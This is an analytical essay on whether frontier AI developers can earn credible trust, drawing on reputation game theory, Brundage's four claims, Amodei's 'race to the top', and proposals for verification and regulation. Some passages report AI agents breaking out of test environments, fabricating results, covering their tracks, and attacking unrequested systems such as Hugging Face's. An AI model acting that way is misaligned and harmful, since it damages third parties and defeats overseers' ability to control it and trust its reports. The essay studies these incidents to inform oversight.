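# Whether an AI developer can build a credible reputation for benign intent

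## What a developer must show, and to whom

An AI developer has a reputation for benign intent when outsiders believe, based on its past behavior, that it has no plan to harm third parties and would make sacrifices to avoid harming them. The question mainly concerns the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Regulators, competitors, foreign governments and the public have to decide how far to rely on what these companies say about themselves, usually without seeing how the companies train, test and guard their models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers keep many of the relevant details confidential, often for legitimate reasons, and that what they publish rarely reveals the exact conditions of a safety test or whether someone softened a bad result.

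In November 2026, Anthropic and its critics publicly disagreed about the company's record. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "our track record validates the overall strategy" and that the company had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. That same month, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement that reached the opposite conclusion. Within a week, the non-profit's newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories. The signatories also based their argument on Anthropic's record. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, they objected to a February 2026 change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy on the safeguards its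 models require. Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell short.

Both sides can cite facts, and a month earlier the blogger thezvi had presented two lists of them in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's list included delaying the company's Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting export controls. A critic, Nathan Calvin, listed $500 billion in deals for computing power, the weakened policy, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the costly decisions on his list. Thezvi saw no nefarious schemes in them but thought other considerations had forced the company's decision in several cases.

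Warnings can also be read in two ways. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their own models were dangerous enough to need independent tests. Experts in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) saw this as a bid for public favour and for influence over the rules, made while both companies were preparing to sell shares. The warnings may be sincere, but an outsider cannot tell from the words alone.

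### Four claims

The most useful account of what would have to be shown comes from Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay of 2024. Brundage is a former policy chief at OpenAI who, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported, went on to found AVERI, an institute that argues for independent safety audits of AI companies. To signal benignness credibly, in his definition, is to demonstrate that an AI system, or an organisation that develops or deploys one, is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders should have high confidence in four claims:

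1. The developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, enable others to cause one, or guard its technology so loosely that thieves could take it and cause one.
2. Its statements about how it evaluates and reduces risks are complete and accurate.
3. Its statements about how people use its technology, and about the restrictions on that use, are complete and accurate.
4. It has no current plan to harm others intentionally, and if that changed, visible signs would appear early enough for others to act.

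Benignness in this sense is broader than benign intent, which only the fourth claim concerns. For that claim, the developer has to show only that others would notice in time if its intentions changed, not that it will always mean well, which nobody could prove.

Because the second and third claims include the word "complete", a company can't support them by truthfully describing one project. Outsiders may still not know what else it is running. For this reason, Brundage wants authorities to track large stocks of computing power and proposes rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims of benignness anywhere in the world.

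The definition also does not count a company as dangerous for putting people out of work, or a country for outcompeting another economically, and he accepts that benignness is often a lower bar than the public should set. He does not specify how much uncertainty an observer should tolerate, and expects the answer to vary with the context. Even so, he judged in 2024 that no pre-release model test in the industry had come near the standard.

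Evidence that would settle the four claims may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also stressed this tension in a 2023 report on how states and companies reveal their intentions in AI. Another difficulty is that the word "signal" suggests the benignness already exists and only needs to be proved, when it may not exist. Evidence deserves weight only if it could have come out against the developer, so outsiders need a test that a dangerous company or a dangerous model would fail.

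### Intention, competence and disposition

Even if the developer's staff are sincere, outsiders must ask whether they are able to do what they intend, such as keep thieves away from the model, run tests that measure the right thing, and contain an experiment. Outsiders must also ask about the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do across situations, including those nobody tested. They need to examine all three because intention, competence and disposition can each fail while the other two hold.

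Disposition is the least familiar of them. Engineers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its conduct line by line. The reward usually captures only part of what they want, so the model can learn to pursue something they never intended. A sincere developer can therefore release a model that does not share the developer's aims, and may not know it.

Evan Hubinger, a team lead at Anthropic, acknowledged this gap in September 2026. He wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to ensure that AI far more capable than people reliably shares human aims (quoted in Davis, *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*). If he is right, better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity would not close the gap.

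This concern also applies to current systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, while others fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. We can't calculate a rate from this count alone, and a model that cheats on one task need not have aims that carry over to others. But the incidents do establish that a model's behaviour sometimes differs from what its developer wants.

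A single incident can involve more than one kind of failure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes how, in 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend the attack. The agents' conduct points to a disposition that the company did not want, while the faulty containment and the two months in which nobody noticed point to a lapse in competence. It matters which of these an outsider blames, because a company can fix a badly configured test in a week but may not know how to fix a disposition. Calvin's list of complaints includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that similar incidents with its own model were best understood as misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back.

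The same distinctions apply to Brundage's four claims. The first covers both competence and disposition, since a failure of either can cause an accident. The second and third require accurate statements, which honesty alone doesn't guarantee, because a developer can be honestly mistaken about its model. Forgoing revenue provides some evidence about the fourth claim but almost none about the first.

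### What overseers and rivals do with doubt

An overseer is anyone with a duty or power to check a developer, such as a regulator, auditor, board, court or legislature. Overseers care most about the first three claims. They need to know that the safeguards exist and work, and that the developer would report it if they did not. Insurers, investors and business customers want much the same assurance. Brundage and colleagues argue that without it, these groups hesitate to use AI where the stakes are high.

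Overseers who lack that confidence seek to compel developers by law. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam said he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but "can't know for sure", because companies report such events voluntarily. He wants mandatory reporting, and he backs bills that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. His complaint is that he can't compare the incident with others that companies don't have to disclose, which would be true even if he trusted OpenAI's motives.

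A rival company or state that distrusts the developer may cut corners on safety or act against it. Rival companies want to know whether the others are taking precautions, because precautions take time. Brundage argues that without credible evidence of this, companies and militaries will cut more corners for fear that less careful competitors will overtake them, and that a company has room to take precautions if it knows the others are taking them.

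The argument depends on how a rival would respond to proof that a developer is careful. Suppose two companies are each choosing between careful and hasty development. If both prefer a world in which both are careful, and would rush only for fear of falling behind, then proof of the other's care removes the reason to rush. If each would gain by rushing whatever the other did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard game theory example in which two players both end up worse off because each follows its own interest. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, note that better information does not help there, since the players already know everything relevant. They need a way for one of them to commit to cooperating if, and only if, the other does. Brundage's signals therefore address the first situation, but help in the second only if something also binds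 the companies.

Rival states have more to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers governments that expect American AI to yield a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could get its way without fear of punishment. The paper stresses that such a lead may be technically impossible, but a government that believed in it might still take preventive military action or develop its own AI recklessly to keep pace. A company's good reputation would give such a government limited reassurance. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, so a developer may be distrusted because of its government, whatever its own conduct.

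### Some terms from game theory

Failures of trust are a regular topic in cooperative AI, the study of how people and machines can reach outcomes that benefit them all. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulty in forming credible commitments, trust or reputation among the things that can prevent mutual gains. The field borrows its terms from game theory, and the example of a car-repair shop is enough to explain them.

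A driver who leaves a car at an unfamiliar garage does not know whether the mechanic is honest or bills for unnecessary parts. That hidden characteristic is the mechanic's *type*, and the mechanic's *reputation* is what the neighbourhood believes about it, based on earlier jobs. Reputation also gives the mechanic something to lose. Dafoe and colleagues describe it as an asset that its owner puts up as collateral for good behaviour, and formal models of repeated play give the conditions under which the collateral is large enough.

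A garage sign reading "honest repairs" is *cheap talk*, since a dishonest mechanic can put up the same sign for the same price. Cheap talk can still be credible, as when drivers believe the garage's posted opening hours because the mechanic gains nothing by misstating them. But it loses credibility as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, and a developer that wants freedom to act as it chooses has different interests from the people who bear the risk.

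A warranty is better evidence of honesty because it is a *costly signal*, an act that is informative because it would be more expensive or less worthwhile for someone with bad intentions. Suppose an honest mechanic's repairs fail once in twenty jobs, a cheat's fail once in two, and each free repair costs the garage $200. The warranty then costs the honest mechanic an average of $10 a job and the cheat $100. If it brings in extra business worth $50 a job, only the honest mechanic gains by offering it, so customers can tell the two apart. If it brings in $150 a job, both mechanics offer it and customers learn nothing. A signal therefore separates honest from dishonest parties only when the reward for being believed is greater than the signal's cost to the honest and less than its cost to the dishonest. For an AI developer, that reward could be very large, in which case an opportunist would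 spend a great deal to look benign.

If a car stalls a month after a repair, the driver cannot tell whether the mechanic was careless or the engine was old. Game theorists call this *imperfect monitoring*, meaning that observers see only noisy evidence of what a player did. Brundage's example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which shows that outsiders can struggle to check a manufacturer's claims even about a technology as narrow as a car.

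*Verification* means checking a claim by evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it, as when a driver pays a second mechanic to check what the first one said. Hostile states have verified claims about nuclear weapons through carefully designed inspections at one another's weapon facilities. For AI, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he describes them as checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

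### Three views

People disagree about which of these can support a credible reputation. One view is that a record of conduct can earn trust, and Amodei makes this kind of case for Anthropic. On his account, a reputation constrains the developer that holds it and also influences competitors. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice.

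Others hold that verification and law must replace trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to the industry policing itself, because financial incentives steer how companies use a technology unless regulation changes those incentives. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have deep access to non-public information, and say outsiders are right to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". They also admit that the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible, and that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level.

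The most pessimistic view is that no reputation can restrain a developer that gains decisive power. Patell and Guest give the main reasons for this view, though they write about states and don't go as far as that conclusion. Good behaviour under today's constraints may be poor evidence of how an actor would behave without them, and the actor's intentions may change as people leave or as power changes what they want. Patell and Guest think credible restraint is very hard to achieve if a decisive lead is certain, and more feasible if the other side is unsure that the lead will come or that its holder would abuse it.

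Much of the disagreement is about facts. Trusting a developer's record makes sense only if outsiders can tell a breach from bad luck, and if developers have kept their promises after doing so became a disadvantage. Verification needs evaluators who have access to the evidence and answer to someone other than the company. Both approaches work better if the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a breach, but neither will slow a race unless rivals would respond to good evidence by slowing down. The most pessimistic view depends on whether a developer could get so far ahead that nobody could punish it. All of these views also face the problem that a company's record describes its people and procedures, and may be weak evidence about a model it trained last month.

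## The case that a record of good conduct can earn trust

A developer with no scruples may still behave well for years if outsiders can see what it does and it has enough to lose by disappointing them. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this happens, and their results are the best argument for taking a company's record seriously.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) introduces the subject with a game between a firm and its customers, which applies easily to a developer and an overseer. In each period, the developer either takes care over safety or cuts corners. At the same time, the overseer either trusts the developer, leaving it free to release its models, or restricts it. Each cell below gives the developer's payoff first and the overseer's second.

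| | Overseer trusts | Overseer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer takes care** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The developer gets 1 more by cutting corners than by taking care, whatever the overseer does. The overseer does better to trust the developer if it thinks the developer will probably take care, and to restrict it if it thinks the developer will probably cut corners. If they play only once, the developer cuts corners, the overseer expects this and restricts it, and each gets 1. If the developer had taken care and the overseer had trusted it, the developer would have got 2 and the overseer 3.

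The developer's incentives change when the interaction is repeated. Suppose the overseer trusts the developer until the first time it cuts corners, and restricts it forever afterwards. Cutting corners then gains the developer 1 today and loses it 1 in every later period. If the discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period, the later losses are worth δ/(1−δ) today, which is at least 1 whenever δ is at least 1/2. A developer that values the next period at least half as much as the present one therefore has no reason to cut corners.

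The overseer learns nothing about the developer from this careful conduct, so it does not really build a reputation. The overseer knew from the start that the developer was an opportunist, and the developer takes care only because of the threat. As Mailath and Samuelson point out, the game that remains after a hundred careful periods is identical to the original game, so under the theory the overseer has no more reason to expect care than it had on the first day. The theory also does not predict that care will happen. Permanent distrust is also an equilibrium, meaning a pattern from which neither player gains by departing alone, and a patient developer's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2.

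### A one per cent chance of good character

The outcome changes if the overseer is slightly unsure what kind of developer it faces. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the developer is a *commitment type*, which always takes care however much it could gain by not doing so, and a 99 per cent chance that the developer is the opportunist in the table.

Mailath and Samuelson trace this device to a 1982 paper by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson on a Prisoner's Dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. Ordinarily the players don't cooperate in such a game, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the first. But a small chance that one player can only reciprocate is enough to restore cooperation.

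Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, obtained a much more general result for a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each concerned only with a single period. If those opponents give any positive probability to the right commitment type, the long-lived player's payoff has a floor that holds in every equilibrium. As the player becomes more patient, the floor approaches what the player could earn by publicly committing to its best fixed course of action. For the developer in the table, that payoff is 2.

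Suppose the opportunist takes care in every period. The overseer restricts the developer only when it thinks the chance of care is at most one half. The commitment type is certain to take care, so when the overseer observes care in such a period, the probability it assigns to that type at least doubles by Bayes' rule. Starting from 1 per cent, it rises to at least 2, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent. Careful acts in periods when the overseer already trusts the developer cannot lower this probability. After six restricted periods, the overseer thinks it more likely than not that the developer always takes care, and trusts it from then on. The opportunist therefore faces at most six restricted periods, which need not be consecutive.

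If all six come at the beginning, the developer gets 0 in each and 2 in every later period. With δ = 0.99, its discounted average payoff is 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88 per period.

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, found a way to derive such floors from relative entropy, a measure of how far a forecast is from the truth. Mailath and Samuelson apply the method to this game. Let μ be the probability that the overseer initially gives to the commitment type. If the developer always takes care, the overseer's forecasting errors over the whole of the game can add up to no more than −log μ (using natural logarithms), which is 4.61 when μ is 0.01. Each period of disbelief uses up at least log 2, or 0.69, of that total, and this again leaves room for six. Because later periods count for less, the total is then multiplied by 1−δ, which gives

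ε = −(1−δ) log μ.

The developer's payoff in any equilibrium is at least w(ε), where w converts forecasting errors into lost payoff. In this game, w falls linearly from 2 at ε = 0 to 0 at ε = log 2. With μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, ε is 0.046 and the guaranteed payoff is about 1.87 out of a possible 2. This is slightly below 1.88 because the formula counts 6.64 periods of disbelief, the exact number of doublings between 1 per cent and certainty, and gives each one full weight.

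The formula requires very little initial trust. If the overseer thinks there is only one chance in a million that the developer is benign, the floor is still 1.60, whatever other intentions it suspects. Patience matters much more. At δ = 0.9, with μ back at 1 per cent, the formula guarantees only 0.67, which is useless to a developer that can always get 1 by cutting corners. If μ is exactly zero, good conduct doesn't help, because it cannot raise the probability of something the overseer has ruled out.

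### Is good conduct enough?

These results show that an opportunist also gains by behaving as a benign developer would. Mailath and Samuelson note that the game has equilibria in which both types take care in every period and the customers never learn which type they face. In the AI developer version of the game, the overseer gets its best payoff of 3 in every period. An overseer whose job is to prevent harm may not mind learning nothing about the developer's character. This seems to me the view's greatest attraction, since the overseer doesn't have to answer the hardest question, what the people in charge really want, as long as the incentives hold.

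Leaks about a company's motives weaken its incentive to maintain a good record less than one might expect. Mailath and Samuelson, drawing on work by Hu, suppose that outsiders receive a clue about the player's type in every period, whatever the player does. If the clues are right 60 per cent of the time, a very patient opportunist is still guaranteed a payoff of at least about 1.77. This is because an overseer who has come to expect cut corners is more surprised by care, and so revises its opinion sharply upward. But once the clues are right about 70 per cent of the time, the guaranteed minimum falls below 1, which the developer can earn by giving up on its reputation.

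But the opportunist and the commitment type have identical records only while the temptation stays the same. At δ = 0.99, an opportunist would lose trust worth 99 units by cutting corners, so it will take care as long as a single lapse gains it less than that. If an opportunity worth 150 comes along, only the opportunist will take it, and their earlier conduct would not have shown which was which. Brundage's fourth claim requires visible warning before a developer turns on others. A clean record doesn't provide that warning, so an overseer relying on it also has to watch the size of the temptation.

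Reputation may also hold the developer to a lower standard than outsiders would like. Suppose overseers can imagine another commitment type that takes care at random, two times in three. They would trust it, since care is still more likely than not. An opportunist that copied it would average 2⅓, compared with 2 from constant care, while the overseer's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. Overseers need far longer to recognise this type, so copying it suits only an extremely patient developer. If they give it a 1 per cent chance, the guaranteed payoff is 0.71 at δ = 0.99, but at δ = 0.999 it is 2.17, compared with 1.99 for constant care. The theorem guarantees the developer a minimum payoff, and the developer has to behave only well enough to keep overseers' trust.

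Outsiders also have to give the developer a chance to show how it behaves. In the table, a developer under restriction still chooses between care and haste, and the overseer sees the choice. If the overseer instead decides first whether the developer may build anything, a refusal produces no evidence that could change the overseer's mind. Levine and Fudenberg found that their result needs modifying in games of this kind, and Mailath and Samuelson describe one in which the firm can remain at a payoff of zero forever, even though customers think it might be the good type. Unlike a complete ban, a limited release under supervision would avoid this trap.

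Users and job applicants resemble the theorem's short-lived opponents because each is mostly concerned with one decision. The results are weaker for a regulator or a rival state, which has its own future to protect. It may be convinced that the developer will act well but still hold back for fear of how the developer would respond later. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, the observer sees a 10 per cent chance that the other player is a type that punishes any departure from an established pattern. That chance is enough to keep the other player's payoff close to 1 when 10 was available, even though the observer never doubts what that player will do next.

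The reputation models above assume that a player chooses its action and knows what it has chosen. This assumption fits AI less well than it fits most industries, because a developer chooses its precautions but doesn't directly choose its AI's disposition. Fear of losing its reputation can make a company test more thoroughly, but it can't make the company notice a flaw that its tests miss. The models also assume that outsiders see every action correctly, and a reputation is harder to keep when outsiders see only noisy evidence.

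### A reputation for keeping one's word

A rule such as "always take care" is easy to write into a game, but as circumstances change, a developer may have good reasons to do something it avoided last year. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) therefore study a player that builds a reputation for doing whatever it announces.

In each period of their model, the player privately learns its costs and gets a fairly good idea of which actions will be possible. It then announces what it intends to do, and acts. Its opponents see the current announcement and whether it kept its word in the past. An honest type keeps its word whenever it can, while an opportunist says and does what it likes. In their example, high quality is cheap to supply in half of all periods and expensive in the rest. A firm known for always supplying high quality would have an average payoff of 0, because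 its losses in expensive periods cancel its gains in cheap ones. A firm known for honesty can announce high quality when it is cheap and low quality otherwise, which gives it an average payoff of 0.5.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a sufficiently patient player, whether honest or opportunistic, can secure nearly all of this benefit in every equilibrium. The player has to know with high probability what it will be able to deliver, since otherwise it will break promises it meant to keep. They cite Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers and then lost the surplus to its foreign operations. The result can also fail if observers can see every past announcement and action, because the opportunist must then also announce the kinds of things that an honest type would announce.

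In this model, a firm can be honest without having benign intent. The honest firm in the example openly announces low quality half the time. An AI developer could likewise announce that it was dropping a safeguard, drop it, and keep a perfect record of honesty. But each announcement in the model covers only one period, so the model doesn't show whether withdrawing a standing promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, counts as breaking one's word.

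### The race to the top

Amodei's practical version of the argument, which he calls a "race to the top", relies on more people than a single overseer. In his September essay, he describes the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. One company publicly adopts a responsible practice. Recruits, customers and sometimes the media reward it, and competitors copy the practice to avoid losing their support. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because no one directs it.

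Dario Amodei gave his fullest example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Anthropic set up an early team for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and published its results for three or four years although the work had no commercial use. Other companies then started similar teams. He said some were inspired by the research and others were worried about their image: "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." He gave a similar account of written principles for models. In 2022, Anthropic had described a method of training a model against such principles, and OpenAI later published its own specification.

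Competitors here are imitating good conduct as the opportunist does in the theorem. Amodei makes a similar point when he says the strategy is "not about being the good guy" but about arranging things so that every company can be one. A rival that opens an interpretability team for appearances still employs people who do interpretability research. But such a company has a reason to copy only what its audience can see, and recruits can see whether a team exists much more easily than whether managers listen to it.

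Copying also removes the first company's advantage. Once every company has an interpretability team, having one no longer distinguishes any of them. Amodei accepts this and says that Anthropic then has to come up with something new, so that companies keep raising the importance of doing the right thing. This works as long as companies can adopt new practices without giving up too much. A practice that would make a company lose its lead would be a harder test than interpretability research was.

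The evidence that rivals do copy is suggestive, though much of it comes from Amodei. In 2025, he said on the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta took 17 months longer than Anthropic to publish a safety framework. The essay grants that competition can push companies to fix their models' faults quickly, but argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. It adds that the slowest company to adopt a practice matters most when one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

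A more recent case gives clearer evidence of influence. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for others to do so. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay by saying that his company would do the same. The order of events and Altman's public reply make it hard to doubt that OpenAI was following Anthropic. But OpenAI had copied only a promise at that point, and thezvi reports that neither company has since given its evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

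Thezvi also doubts one of the signals that drive the race. Applicants have to fit Anthropic's culture to get a job there, so they may cite a responsible practice as their reason for joining because they think the company wants to hear it. Competitors who hear the same reason then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Thezvi acknowledges that the result may still be good, but it depends on a mistake that competitors could discover.

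A larger drawback, which Amodei concedes, is that being in front speeds up the whole field. He says the race to the top works best for the company in front, which has more influence over the others. Thezvi replies that rivals then copy the leader's pace as well as its safety practices, which is a bad trade if the practices fall well short of what is needed. Amodei does not claim that the mechanism is sufficient. In a passage thezvi quotes, he writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

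### Judging trustworthiness without promises

Much of this record consists of commitments and whether companies kept them. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that this may be the wrong evidence to focus on. Every company wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it, so outsiders who ask for commitments must then find ways to enforce them. Rosenstock proposes judging how trustworthy a developer is in general from any of its behavior that others can observe.

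Beneficence signalling, in this account, covers all the ways developers can express that their technology and the way they build it are good for society. It includes ethical principles and press releases, as well as omissions and ordinary business decisions. A company can't control which of these signals outsiders treat as evidence. If it advertises a good score on one fairness test and leaves out a poor score on a related one, it has said nothing false, but anyone who notices the omission can learn from it.

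Rosenstock writes that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected". Published principles don't reveal them, because a developer with bad intentions could publish the same ones. Even if the people who wrote the principles are sincere, they may be describing only their own hopes if nothing inside the company makes it act on them. Outsiders should therefore look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator demonstrates the agility that would help it escape. Bright colours are less reliable evidence that a frog is poisonous, because some harmless frogs have evolved them too. A signal that could be faked can still be credible if it carries a cost, as the garage's warranty does.

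Rosenstock and O'Connor had earlier tested this idea in a mathematical model of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players who had defected could apologise. Cooperation could evolve despite insincere apologies if apologising either lowered the apologiser's payoff or was hard to fake. Cooperation also required the same players to meet repeatedly, and some of them to accept apologies at the outset despite the risk of exploitation. The theorem about reputation similarly requires a probability of good character above zero, so in both cases somebody has to extend a little trust before there is a record to justify it.

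Rosenstock adopts the philosopher Karen Jones's definition of trustworthiness. A party is trustworthy in some area if it is competent there and would treat the fact that someone is counting on it as a compelling reason to act as they expect. Outsiders can look for evidence that a developer is competent and knows who depends on it, but they will find it much harder to establish that this knowledge affects its decisions. Rosenstock suggests that research on explaining AI systems' outputs might help, but does not offer a test. The paper provides a framework and does not study how well any particular signal predicts conduct.

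The framework does identify a problem with relying on a list of good signs. Once people reward a sign that companies can produce without what it stands for, companies start producing it. Rosenstock's example is the colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. An overseer that favoured any developer with an ethics board and a published safety framework would soon find many developers with both. Rosenstock recommends using a variety of measures and adjusting them as companies adapt, to make good conduct the most rational response to the incentives.

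## The case for verification and law in place of trust

Companies learn to produce whatever signs of good character the public rewards, so some people conclude that outsiders shouldn't try to judge character at all. They want outsiders to check what a developer does, and the law to make it take precautions, whether or not it means well. Air travel already works this way. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

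When the paper appeared, many AI companies had published ethical principles. These principles weren't binding, and outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a company was following them. The paper therefore asked developers to make *verifiable claims*, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof.

### From an assurance to a claim

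No observation could contradict the sentence "we take safety seriously". A developer could replace it with three claims that might be found false:

1. Before we released this model, an outside team spent four weeks trying to make it help with a biological weapon, and we have published every attempt that succeeded.
2. We log everything our AI agents do in internal tests, and a member of staff reviews any attempt to reach an outside system within 24 hours.
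3. From January to March, we trained no model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, apart from those listed here.

Brundage and colleagues describe institutional, software and hardware mechanisms for checking claims, and each of these examples relies mainly on one of these three types. Institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives and make their conduct easier to see. They include outside audits, rewards for reporting flaws, shared records of accidents, and red-team exercises, which involve attacking a system to find its weaknesses. To check the first claim, an auditor could ask the outside team whether it had four weeks, and compare its notes with what the company published.

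The paper discusses software mechanisms that provide evidence about a particular system, including audit trails, interpretability research and ways of training models without exposing private data. An auditor could test whether anyone reviews forbidden connection attempts by having an agent make one. Such reviews are meant to catch incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Hardware mechanisms include secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and giving academics enough computing power to test companies' claims. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second. In 90 days, they can perform at most about 15.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the listed training runs used 9 × 10²⁵ and customers used 6 × 10²⁵, the remaining 0.6 × 10²⁵ is too little for a hidden run above the limit in the third claim. But this check works only if the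 auditor knows about every chip, including any the company rents elsewhere.

Evaluators have since taken up the same approach. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders working inside AI companies try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

### What checks can reach

Checks of this kind can cover a developer's acts, the computing power and data it uses, its procedures and its test results, but not its motives or future choices. An auditor who confirmed all three claims still wouldn't know whether the company's directors cared about the people a model might hurt, or only about avoiding a scandal. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims can't be verified, and say governments and standards organisations are also needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

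Supporters of verification can accept that it doesn't reveal a developer's motives, because a badly guarded model is just as dangerous when its makers mean well. Knowledge of motives also goes out of date when managers leave or a company comes under financial pressure. An overseer that can inspect a company every few months has less need to predict what its managers will want next year, as long as no single decision between inspections can do irreversible harm.

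The model's disposition is harder to set aside, since a company could pass every inspection and still train a model that behaves dangerously in a situation nobody tried. Checking earlier stages of development helps somewhat. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Earlier checks provide more chances to notice bad behaviour, but they do not guarantee how the model will behave in untested situations.

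### Making restraint compulsory

An overseer who can check a developer's conduct still needs a way to change it. In the game between a developer and an overseer, the developer gained 1 by cutting corners, and only the loss of future trust could deter it. Suppose instead that the law fines developers who cut corners, and that overseers catch one in four of them. A developer would then do better not to cut corners if the fine were above 4, even if it didn't care about its reputation or future. If better checks let overseers catch half, a fine above 2 would be enough.

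Fines work less well when a developer has more to gain from breaking the rules. If overseers caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed 600 to deter a developer from an opportunity worth 150. That could be more than the company owns, which is a reason to let the authorities stop a dangerous project before it starts.

Law also reduces the competitive disadvantage of restraint. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the law imposed the same delay on all of them, none would lose ground to another by waiting, and even careless companies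 would have to show the same restraint.

Amodei makes this argument himself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his warning that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. His November essay outlines a law, based on five principles, that would cover only companies whose models are at or near the frontier of capability. The last column of the table gives an example of how a company might break each rule.

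| Principle | What the law would require | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Staff use a new model before anyone has assessed it |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block releases, training and internal use | A company trains a model after the government has blocked it |
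| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the access that employees have | Evaluators can't open safety records that staff can |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | Researchers use the model for this on day 30 |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety | Unclear until someone sets the levels |

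The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The essay leaves the capability levels in the fifth principle to such an agency and suggests no figures.

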